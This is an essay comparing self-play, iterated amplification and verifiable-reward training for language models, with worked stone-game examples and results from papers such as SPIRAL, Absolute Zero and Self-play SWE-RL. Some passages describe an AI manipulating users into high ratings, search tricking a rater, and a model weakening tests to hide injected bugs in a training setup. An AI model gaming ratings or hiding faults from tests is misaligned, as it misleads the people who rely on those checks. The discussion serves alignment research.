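*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) still describes the success of reinforcement learning in language models as puzzling, because a single reward given after hundreds of thousands of tokens contains so little information. Part of the answer may be that a model that has already learned many strategies needs few bits to choose between them. Choosing the best of 1,000 strategies takes about 10 bits, while describing that strategy from scratch might take millions. A Go program that starts from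 random parameters has no learned strategies to choose from, so its knowledge must come from another source.

### The same games with and without the winner

Thinking Machines' calculation concerns a reward rule that the learner doesn't know. In Go, the rule is public, and anyone who knows it can score a finished game, so by that measure the result gives them no information. This leads to a more basic objection to self-play, that simulating games would seem to create nothing new if the rules already determine every result.

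A small test case shows what is right about this. Imagine two files that record random play in the stone game from a pile of four. The first file lists only the moves, for example "1, 2, 1". The second lists the same games and adds the winner. Since whoever takes the last stone wins, the first player wins whenever the number of moves is odd, so anyone who knows the rules can restore the missing line by counting. If m stands for the moves and z for the winner,

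H(z | m) = 0, and therefore H(m, z) = H(m).

The second file contains no more information than the first. Someone who knows the rules doesn't need either file, because they can play random games themselves.

A learner that only copies the moves cannot tell which ones are better unless it also works out who won. The rules already implied which moves were better, but finding out required playing the games and counting the wins.

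The moves alone can't replace the rules. Suppose the rule were reversed, so that whoever takes the last stone loses. Random players would produce the same lists of moves, but the best moves would change. With five stones left, the right move is to take two under the original rule and one under the reversed rule. A learner given only the moves can't distinguish the two games, even with an unlimited number of records. If these two rules are the only possibilities, a single recorded winner provides the one bit needed to identify the right one, and the rest of good play can be computed from it.

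### Information for a reasoner with limited time

The calculations so far have used Claude Shannon's theory of information, which does not account for how much work that computation takes. It measures what an observer could work out with unlimited time. In this theory, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source, a result called the data processing inequality.

In chess, this captures little of what a player needs to know. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and that a short program could in principle find perfect play by trying every continuation. Perfect play therefore adds almost no information to the rules for an observer with unlimited time. Yet the chess network of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, has tens of millions of parameters, and it learned without any human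 games.

Xu and colleagues had already proposed a measure that depends on the observer, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Their motivating example is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. In Shannon's sense it contains a lot of information about the plans, but this is useless to someone who can't break the code. Decrypting the message increases the *usable* information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes in restating the definition:

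I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

V is the set of prediction methods available to the observer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any of these methods can achieve when predicting Y without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. If V contains every possible method, the result is Shannon's measure.

In the stone game with four stones and random players, the first player wins 62.5% of games, so the winner has an entropy of 0.95 bits. An observer who can count the moves predicts the winner perfectly and gets all 0.95 bits from the record. A second observer can read the first move, and the winner's name if it is recorded, but can't count. This observer gets only about 0.05 bits from the moves alone, because the first move changes the first player's chance of winning from 62.5% to either 75% or 50%. Writing the winner at the end of the record raises this observer's usable information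 to 0.95 bits, although it adds no information in Shannon's sense. The 0.05 bits are the part that matters for choosing a move, since the observer can learn from them that taking one stone is better.

Finzi and colleagues object that usable information limits the time for making a prediction but not for finding a good predictor. It also measures only how unpredictable the data remain, whereas they want to know how much structure a learner can extract. Their alternative considers every program P that can calculate the probability of the data X within a time limit T. The best one, P*, minimises

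|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its average surprise at the data. They call the length of P* the *epiplexity* of the data and its remaining surprise the *time-bounded entropy*. Random coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as any other, and a high entropy. A sequence that simply alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

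By these measures, computation can create information. Suppose a secure random-number generator turns 100 random bits into a million. The output's Shannon entropy is still 100 bits, but for an observer who can't break the generator, it has nearly a million bits of apparent randomness. This added randomness doesn't help a player, because the output contains almost no structure that such an observer could learn.

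Other simple rules do produce learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, after 48 rounds in which every cell was updated based on its own state and its two neighbours'. The models quickly learned to predict the final row under one rule and made no progress under another. Under a third, they kept improving with more training and acquired a lot of structural information. The three processes were almost equally simple and took the same amount of computation to run. Playing more simulated games likewise doesn't guarantee that there will be more to learn.

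Their chess experiment most closely resembles the two files of stone games. They trained networks on human games from Lichess, with the final board position written either before or after the moves. The moves determine the final position, so both versions contain the same Shannon information. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is much harder. With enough computation, networks that saw the board first acquired more structural information, even though their predictions were less accurate. After further training on 50,000 examples, these board-first networks were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and considerably better at judging who was ahead. With little computation, the difference in structural information disappeared.

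The experiment supports the claim that a limited learner can learn different things from the same facts. It is only indirect evidence about self-play, because humans played the games and the researchers varied where the board appeared rather than whether there was a winner. They also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee useful knowledge. They attribute the structure in AlphaZero's network to the computation of self-play, but give no measurement.

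That structure can even shrink when the learner has more computation. In another experiment with rows of cells, networks with limited computation learned more patterns for guessing the final row as their computation increased. Beyond a certain amount, simulating the process in small steps worked better, and the estimated epiplexity suddenly fell. The stone game has a similar shortcut. A player can memorise the right move for every pile, which takes more memory as the piles grow, or notice that it should always leave a multiple of three. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Go, so a strong player has to store a great deal.

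The objection that simulation creates nothing new therefore holds only for an observer with unlimited time, and it applies equally to demonstrations. The rules of Go already imply which moves are good, and a professional's games are valuable because the professional has spent years working some of this out. An imitator gets the results with little work, but a fixed overseer has worked out only so much. A program that plays itself can keep working out more, though only what the rules of its game imply.

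## Amplification, where the overseer improves with the learner

Christiano's proposal gets round the limits of a fixed overseer by letting the overseer use the learner as an assistant. Christiano and colleagues call the method *iterated amplification*. It starts with an overseer, H, and a model, X, and repeats these steps:

1. H receives a question and asks X some smaller questions that would help to answer it.
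2. H combines X's answers into an answer to the original question.
3. Training adjusts X to give H's combined answer directly, without the smaller questions.

For example, a person H comparing two designs for a city's transit system could ask X which is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong with each. At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and X learns only the answers that H can give alone. Once X can give those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer.

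*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M, and imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). Each round is ordinary imitation, but Amp(M) improves when M does, just as the search in AlphaGo Zero improves when its network does.

The premise about demonstrations still applies to how questions are split, since X can't learn a method of splitting that H never uses. It doesn't apply to the answers in the same way, because X helps produce them. An argument against fixed overseers therefore doesn't settle whether amplification can match self-play.

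In the stone game it can. Suppose H knows the rules but not the winning strategy, and has to say whether the player to move can win from a given pile. If no stones are left, H answers "no" without help. Otherwise H asks X the same question about each pile the player could leave, and answers "yes" if X answers "no" for at least one of them. If X learns to copy H's answers perfectly, it is right about 0 stones after one round, 1 and 2 after two rounds, 3 after three, and 4 and 5 after four. After ten rounds it is right about every pile up to 14, including 14 itself, where the averages from random games pick the wrong move. X learns this without any games being played, and H never has to notice that the multiples of three are the losing piles.

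### People consulting copies of themselves

HCH is the idealised limit of this process. In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano considered this the best way he knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

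A commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the chain ever ends, since nobody does any work if Hugh passes each question on unchanged. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it ends if Hugh answers the easy questions himself and breaks up the hard ones. To prove a conjecture, Hugh might ask for proofs of three lemmas, and the copy working on one lemma might ask for proofs of three simpler ones, until some copy can write a proof unaided.

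Circular questions cause more trouble. If Hugh always repeats the machine's answer, "yes" and "no" are both consistent answers to the same question. The commenter cousin_it imagined a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes each reader into returning it. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition if the chain of questions never ends, and said he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right solution. In AlphaGo Zero, the results of finished games keep the value estimates from becoming circular in this way.

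cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels of people, each of whom has one day and can ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that this is roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people can also pass each other pointers. cousin_it doubted it, because one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. The tree contains about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years, so Christiano's guess depends less on total effort than on whether people can divide the work into pieces that a newcomer can finish in a day.

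### The argument about grounding

Gurkenglas and Steiner also discussed the end of the chain under Christiano's essay on AlphaGo Zero. Gurkenglas thought the end of the chain might ground X in reality, while Steiner held that simulated games give a signal that X lacks. Christiano called AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded". He added that it is also more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and that this was part of the motivation for his experiments.

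In the stone game, Gurkenglas is right that all the other answers can be worked out from the answer for an empty pile. But that information takes ten rounds to reach 14 stones, and X's answers about large piles are noise until it gets close. Random playouts immediately give useful information about many piles. With 11 stones, for instance, they favour the winning move, while amplification needs eight rounds to reach the right answer. Steiner identified a real advantage of learning from results, though X does get a signal without them.

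### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether X can learn reliably while the system it copies keeps changing. They replaced the human with a program that knew how to split each question. The program could also ask a few primitive questions, which always received correct answers. These were the tasks:

| Task | Question for X | Primitive questions | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
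| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k shuffles? | Where does it go in one shuffle? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | How is it defined? What is f(a, b)? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern add up to? | What is one particular value? | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label does this point's group have? | What is a random neighbour? Are two points connected? Does this point have a label? | 20,000 |
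| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | What is a random neighbour? Is there a direct link? | 24,000 |

To find an item's position after 13 identical shuffles, for example, the program queries X for the item's position after 6, queries X again for where an item in that position goes after another 6, and looks up the last shuffle itself. A separate model, H′, learned to imitate how the program splits questions and combines answers, so the researchers needed few calls to the program.

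X learned all five tasks without receiving rewards or the correct answers to the full questions. Training was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning on the true answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, but it needed only the calls in the table, rather than the tens of millions of correct answers that supervised learning required.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes iterated amplification as building a training signal "from scratch", whereas *expert iteration*, AlphaGo Zero's method, reinforces an existing one. "From scratch" is a slight overstatement, because the primitive questions supplied correct facts and the program supplied correct ways to combine them. The results support Gurkenglas's view that reliable answers to the lowest-level questions can be enough, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge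 that the experiments don't show that people can split up real problems.

The shortest-path task came closest to self-play. To decide which neighbour of x to visit first on the way to y, the program queried X with that same question. It then got an alternative, either by querying X again or by picking a random neighbour, checked that both suggestions had a direct link from x, and used X to judge which was closer to y. Querying X with the original question was useful because the program compared its answer with an alternative. X's distance estimates served much the same purpose as AlphaGo Zero's estimates of who will win, and a direct link to y kept them from becoming circular.

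Errors can build up in such a scheme. Suppose X miscopies a random 1% of the answers it learns. The program needs no help with two or three shuffles, so X is right 99% of the time. For four to seven shuffles, the program needs two correct answers from X, and X then has to copy the result correctly, so its accuracy falls to 0.99³, or 97%. By 32 to 63 shuffles, it is down to 0.99³¹, or 73%. In the experiments, X was always less accurate than the amplified system it copied, and that system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below. The researchers used a running average of X's parameters to answer subquestions, and early tests suggested that this made training more stable. They also started with small problems and increased the size only when X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly, though supervised learning needs such a schedule for these tasks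 too.

### Asking the model to play games

An overseer H who knows the rules of a game can also use amplification to train a learner X. To compare two moves in Go, H plays out games from each one, asking X for every subsequent move and counting the score at the end. Distinguishing a 60% chance of winning from 50% takes about 200 games for each of the two moves, so at 200 moves per game, H has to ask X about 80,000 questions. X then learns to choose the better move directly. This combines the policy improvement of earlier sections with imitation, and it works even if X begins by playing at random.

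Wherever H can apply the rules, amplification can therefore recover the signal that Steiner says is missing. This answers his objection about Go, but it doesn't help with the transit system, because H can't play out a city's next ten years and score the result.

It also matters whether X has to keep track of the board itself throughout the game. If it gets 1% of positions wrong, only about 13% of 200-move games stay correct throughout, and the results of the rest may carry little information. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* that a model can learn to track the board well. They trained a network on game records in text form until it could update positions, list legal moves and recognise the end of a game. A tree search that used the network for all three tasks reached grandmaster level in chess while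 considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision.

They also trained the model to write out the search in its own text. In one chess position, the model's immediate judgment favoured the wrong move, but its written search found the only winning one. Its strength increased smoothly with the size of the search. A model trained by imitation can thus learn to search and find moves it would otherwise miss. However, the values in its training examples came from game engines such as Stockfish, so this model had not taught itself to evaluate positions.

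Carrying out a search is easier than reproducing the learning that follows from many searches. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes imagines a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that learns to predict a game-playing program's moves over a million steps of the program's training. The transformer's parameters are then frozen. To continue the program's improvement, the frozen transformer would have to simulate a million updates to another network. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but thinks no practical transformer could.

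A commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself and use them in later steps, so it doesn't have to do all the learning in a single pass through the network. Byrnes answered by imagining a language model trained on text without any linear algebra and then given the textbooks. He predicted that it would fail to build on them, because each note it wrote would depend on concepts it hadn't learned in training. The commenter agreed that current models would fail but thought that larger ones, perhaps with reinforcement learning, might succeed. Nobody in the discussion had run the experiment.

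Iterated amplification avoids this difficulty by updating X's parameters after each batch of work. Byrnes would say that the learning then comes from the training loop, not from imitation. That usage is fair, but it makes "imitation" narrower in his argument than in Christiano's scheme. A loop of many rounds of imitation can do what AlphaGo Zero does, even though an imitator that never changes may be unable to.

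### Why anyone would give up results

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for designing a method that avoids using results as a training signal. Some results arrive too late to be useful, since the long-term effects of a transit system might take ten years to appear. Others are available sooner but measure the wrong thing. A program trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings. In iterated amplification, the goal is implicit in how H weighs the answers, such as how much extra cost a shorter journey justifies, and X is supposed to learn this along with the rest of the task.

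In the comments on the essay about AlphaGo Zero, Gurkenglas asked how anyone knew that tree search fails to preserve alignment. Ofer replied that the search maximises whatever computable utility function it is given, so if that function is imperfect, strong enough optimisation leads away from what people want. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 tricks the rater into giving it the top score, and honest answers always score lower. Under the same rating rule, a program that submits its first answer tricks the rater 0.1% of the time, while one that generates 1,000 answers and submits the best-rated one does so 63% of the time.

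Christiano hoped that "thinking longer" could replace search directed at a simple goal, making a nearly aligned policy both smarter and more aligned. Ofer objected that training X to copy the longer thinking is not automatically safe either. He also expected the safety requirements to slow development considerably. Assuming that the copying step uses only safe supervised learning, he gave a 5% chance that an organisation could build an aligned, generally capable system this way in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, and a 30% chance for at most ten times. These are one commenter's guesses from several years ago, but they concern a delay for safety that the developers of a Go program don't face.

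A simulation has an outcome, as a game does, but an overseer can use that outcome without making it the goal. H might ask X to simulate passenger numbers for each transit design, then decide how much weight to give those numbers relative to noise or cost. This protects against a bad reward only to the extent that H notices when the simulation is misleading.

### Errors over many rounds

Later experiments have tested parts of this process, mostly without a human overseer. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small networks on easy problems, had them answer slightly harder ones, and added those answers to their training data. A network that began with correct sums of up to 16 digits learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The numbers grew by one digit each round, and nobody checked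 the intermediate answers. The digits were in reverse order, which makes addition easier for such networks.

The same approach failed on multiplication and mazes because wrong answers in one round caused more wrong answers in the next. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche". They prevented it by filtering answers by length and taking majority votes, neither of which requires knowing the right answer. *CycleDistill* (2025) reports similar damage in machine translation. Flawed training data in one round could lower quality by 30 to 40 points on a standard score, and later rounds made recovery harder. Training on accurate examples helped repair the damage.

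Flaws don't always grow, though. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new copies of the original model on the previous version's output. In the tests on generated documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. It grew reliably when they kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers over the original model's. None of these models had an overseer who split up questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about amplification.

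Systems that do split up questions can fail when the answers to the parts are unreliable. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model writes programs that can call further copies of a model, which is similar to HCH but more limited. Extra levels of calls made Qwen3-Coder worse on average, because its frequent programming errors spread to the calls below. A reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), found other failures with two levels. In a test that required finding a number in a long text, the calls returned well-known physical constants instead of searching.

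As a partial remedy, *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) suggests passing back only the answer to each subquestion and discarding the reasoning behind it. This keeps a false step from directly misleading the other branches, but a wrong answer still can. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes failing to propose a useful action from proposing one but failing to select it. More proposals reduce only the first kind of error, so the method also needs some informative way to choose among them.

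Voting can make each step reliable enough for long tasks when errors are random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each one until one answer leads by k votes. If a model is right 90% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 9ᵏ). A lead of 5 votes is enough to complete 1,000 steps without error at least 90% of the time, and a lead of 8 is enough for a million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so having many steps doesn't by itself make amplification fail.

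Votes can't correct a mistake that most copies of the model share. In the earlier chess example, half the players fell into a trap and 40% found the right move. If copies of X answered in those proportions, the trap would win about 86% of votes that require a lead of 8, and about 99% of those that require a lead of 20. Training X on the winning answer would then reinforce the mistake. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) finds that self-training is limited even when an exact program checks every answer. Training a model on its own verified solutions made it more successful over several rounds, but the original model solved more problems when both had enough attempts at each one. The training had mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach.

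## Tasks whose answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a *checker* can take the place of the rules of a game. This is a program that decides by fixed rules whether an answer is correct. It might compare a final number with the known answer, run code against a set of tests, or verify every step of a formal proof. Researchers call training on its results *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. A language model writes several answers to each problem, the checker marks them, and training makes the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less probable.

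The premise that only the rules decide the result largely holds here. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the verdict as r = V(x, y), which is 1 if y is exactly the right answer to problem x and 0 otherwise. But while people write the rules of Go only once, here they usually have to supply a reference answer or tests for each problem, and any of these may be wrong.

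The premise that every game has a result changes more. Every attempt still gets a result, but almost all the results may be the same. When two random players finish a game that cannot end in a draw, one of them wins, whereas a random program almost never works. If the only correct program is 20 tokens long and each token could be any of 100,000, a random guess is right on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

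A common training method shows what happens when every attempt fails. It compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If one of eight answers is right, its A is 2.65 and each wrong answer's A is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every rᵢ equals the mean, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups contain only wrong answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs to learn something new from these problems.

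### Starting from a model that sometimes succeeds

The usual remedy is to start from a model trained by imitation. Qwen2.5-7B, a model trained to predict text, solved 9.9% of the problems in one maths training set with a single attempt at each. At a 10% success rate, a group of eight answers includes at least one correct one 57% of the time, which is enough for training to begin.

Yue and colleagues see the need for earlier training as a basic difference from AlphaGo Zero, which started with random parameters. A language model has so many possible answers that it would almost never find a correct one without that training. For programming and visual problems, developers usually start from models that have also learned to follow instructions, because training is otherwise unstable and less effective.

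Even strong advocates of learning from results rely on some imitation. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) uses *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), further training on example answers, to stabilize the model's output format before reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning without good demonstrations often stalls on harder tasks. But according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), SFT before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the starting model is weak and can do harm when that model is already strong.

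### Practising on games, testing on maths

Another way to avoid endless failure is to train language models on actual games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and learned only from the final result, which was determined by the rules of the game. The models had already been trained on human data, and people chose the games.

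For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 games by "experts". They then tested every version on eight sets of reasoning problems, mostly maths and science, which neither kind of training had covered. These are the average scores:

| Starting model | Before training | After copying expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
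| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play had the highest average for all five models, though with Llama, imitation did better on two of the eight tests. The experts were copies of a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, so the table doesn't show how well imitating skilled humans would work. Self-play also trained on 51,200 samples (400 steps of 128), about twice the number of expert games.

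Performance also depended on the opponent, and it collapsed when the model trained against a random player. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off. In self-play it won 51% to 52% of games against a version from 16 steps earlier, so it always had a well-matched opponent.

Using one model for both sides caused another problem. If the player who moves first usually wins, a win is weak evidence that this player reasoned well. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted each role's average result from its score. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, a first player who averages 0.3 gets 0.7 for a win and −1.3 for a loss. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

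Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as much as training on all three games together, even though a three-card game contains very little mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that the model increasingly worked through cases one by one, doing so in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions late in training. They take this as evidence that it learned general reasoning patterns from the games. The model may instead have learned these patterns earlier, from the text it was trained to imitate, and learned from the games to use them more often.

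### Tasks the model sets itself

A model can also adjust the difficulty by inventing its own tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. Given a program that doubles a number and then adds one, for example, the model might have to do one of the following:

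- predict the output for the input 4
- find an input that gives the output 9
- write the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs.

The Python interpreter checks both the tasks and the answers. It rejects a proposed program that crashes, uses certain risky packages, or gives different outputs when run twice. For the second kind of task, it accepts any input that produces the right output. For the third, it also tests the program on input-output pairs the solver hasn't seen.

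The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, unless every attempt fails, in which case it earns nothing. A task solved once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, and one solved seven times earns it 0.125.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Coder as the starting model, this training raised the average score on programming and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of this size in the comparison, trained on 57,000 maths problems selected by people, scored 48.6. But that model started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and from there Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8. With Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, while training on problems chosen by people gained 4.5. The self-set tasks were therefore roughly as useful as problems chosen by people, but not clearly better.

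The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this last stage of training, for which Zhao and colleagues supplied one example program that returned its input unchanged. The starting models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

Related systems use self-play for other tasks. R-Zero trains a challenger and a solver together on several kinds of reasoning. Tool-R0, described in *SPADE* (2026), sets itself tasks in using software tools and works better when the task proposer and the solver don't share parameters. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains a model on generated images, without outside data. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on visual maths from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. These figures depend on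 a language model's scoring of the test answers.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, doubt that a model can get very far this way. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, they argue, but not the knowledge contained in real software. Their own system therefore works on real code, in the following steps:

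1. The model explores a software project and finds out how to run its tests.
2. It breaks the code, then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage.
3. A series of automatic checks confirms that the original code passed the tests and the damaged code fails some of them, and that every changed file contributes to the failure.
4. The same model, now in the role of solver, sees the removed tests and tries to repair the code.
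5. The full tests decide whether it succeeded. If it failed, its attempt can become a new bug to repair.

Self-play training raised the model's success rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model stayed ahead of an otherwise identical one that learned from human-written problem descriptions and tests. Both models learned from results, so this comparison concerns who sets the tasks, not imitation. The self-play also relied on humans, who wrote the software projects and the tests that served as the checker, and on a starting model that had already learned from demonstrations.

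A model that only repaired bugs left over from an earlier run did worse than one that kept making new bugs, so fresh tasks seem to matter. But rewarding the model for bugs of suitable difficulty was hardly better than rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that the share of successful repairs, a single noisy number, carries too little information about how to make a better bug. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model mostly changed single lines, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and it learned little from these bugs. It learned more when they told it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes.

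Theorem proving has the strictest checkers. In a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step of a proof, so a lucky guess at the conclusion doesn't count. The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) has a conjecturer that proposes theorems and a prover that tries to prove them. *Bourbaki* (2025) explains that the conjecturer tries to propose theorems just beyond the prover's current ability, and that the prover also practises on the original training theorems. STP starts from a language model and existing theorems. Another system, Minimo, learns to prove theorems from scratch, which brings it closer to AlphaGo Zero, as *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes.

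A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to cluster around particular topics even when it starts from varied examples, and that training can become unstable because the tasks keep changing. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* adds that the conjecturer and the prover are cooperating. The mathematical guarantees for self-play in zero-sum games therefore don't apply to them.

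### Giving both models many attempts

All these systems improved at solving problems, but they may have learned only to find solutions more reliably that they could already reach. To test this, Yue and colleagues used *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

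where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one correct answer in ten attempts, for instance, pass@1 is 0.1 and pass@5 is 0.5.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose the starting model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 45%, while its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

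Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model also solved few problems that the starting model had not. In a competition with 30 problems, the starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of those.

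This is good evidence that most of the improvement came from using existing abilities more reliably. The loss of breadth is less certain. After 150 steps, models trained with six different algorithms had pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7% on the 821 problems, and some scored slightly above the starting model. On an easier test, all six did. The clear decline came with longer training.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its starting model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that copying a stronger teacher can add new reasoning patterns, while current training on results cannot. This reverses the argument for self-play, at least for the student. But DeepSeek-R1 had trained on results at a large scale, so its student may have copied something that a model first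 learned from a checker.

### What counts as a new ability

One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. The competition with 30 problems was AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues used. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if the reasoning is correct too. By that measure, trained models did better at every number of attempts. But assessing reasoning is much harder than comparing two numbers.

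Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that the starting model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems in one set and 5 of 6 in another. But soundness depends partly on how it is defined. In one solution that they print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, and the model reaches the right answer, 73.

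Other researchers looked for tasks at which the starting model always fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used the Manufactoria-HAS tasks, on which a model never fully succeeded in 128 attempts per task. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all 100 test tasks. The paper also cites ProRL, another method, as having expanded what a model can do on puzzles it initially solved poorly. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a smaller gain on mazes with two turns. The starting model solved none in up to 512 attempts, and the trained model solved about 10%.

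The maze paper concludes that the starting model could never produce a valid solution, "regardless of sampling budget", but 512 attempts can't establish that. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 512 about 60% of the time. Strictly speaking, a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so reinforcement learning can never produce an answer that was impossible before. But the same is true of AlphaGo Zero, because a player that chooses random legal moves has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game.

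A large enough increase in a model's chance of success amounts to a new ability in practice. If a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole solution about twice in ten billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Nobody would have seen the model solve the problem before this training, even though one could describe the training as sharpening what the model already knew.

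*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a model that never sees a complete success first needs some outside structure, such as easier versions of the problem. The developers of the Generals.io program similarly began with the two generals close together. A program learning Go from scratch through self-play gets wins and losses at every level of skill, so it always has a next step, but in mathematics someone or something has to provide the intermediate steps.

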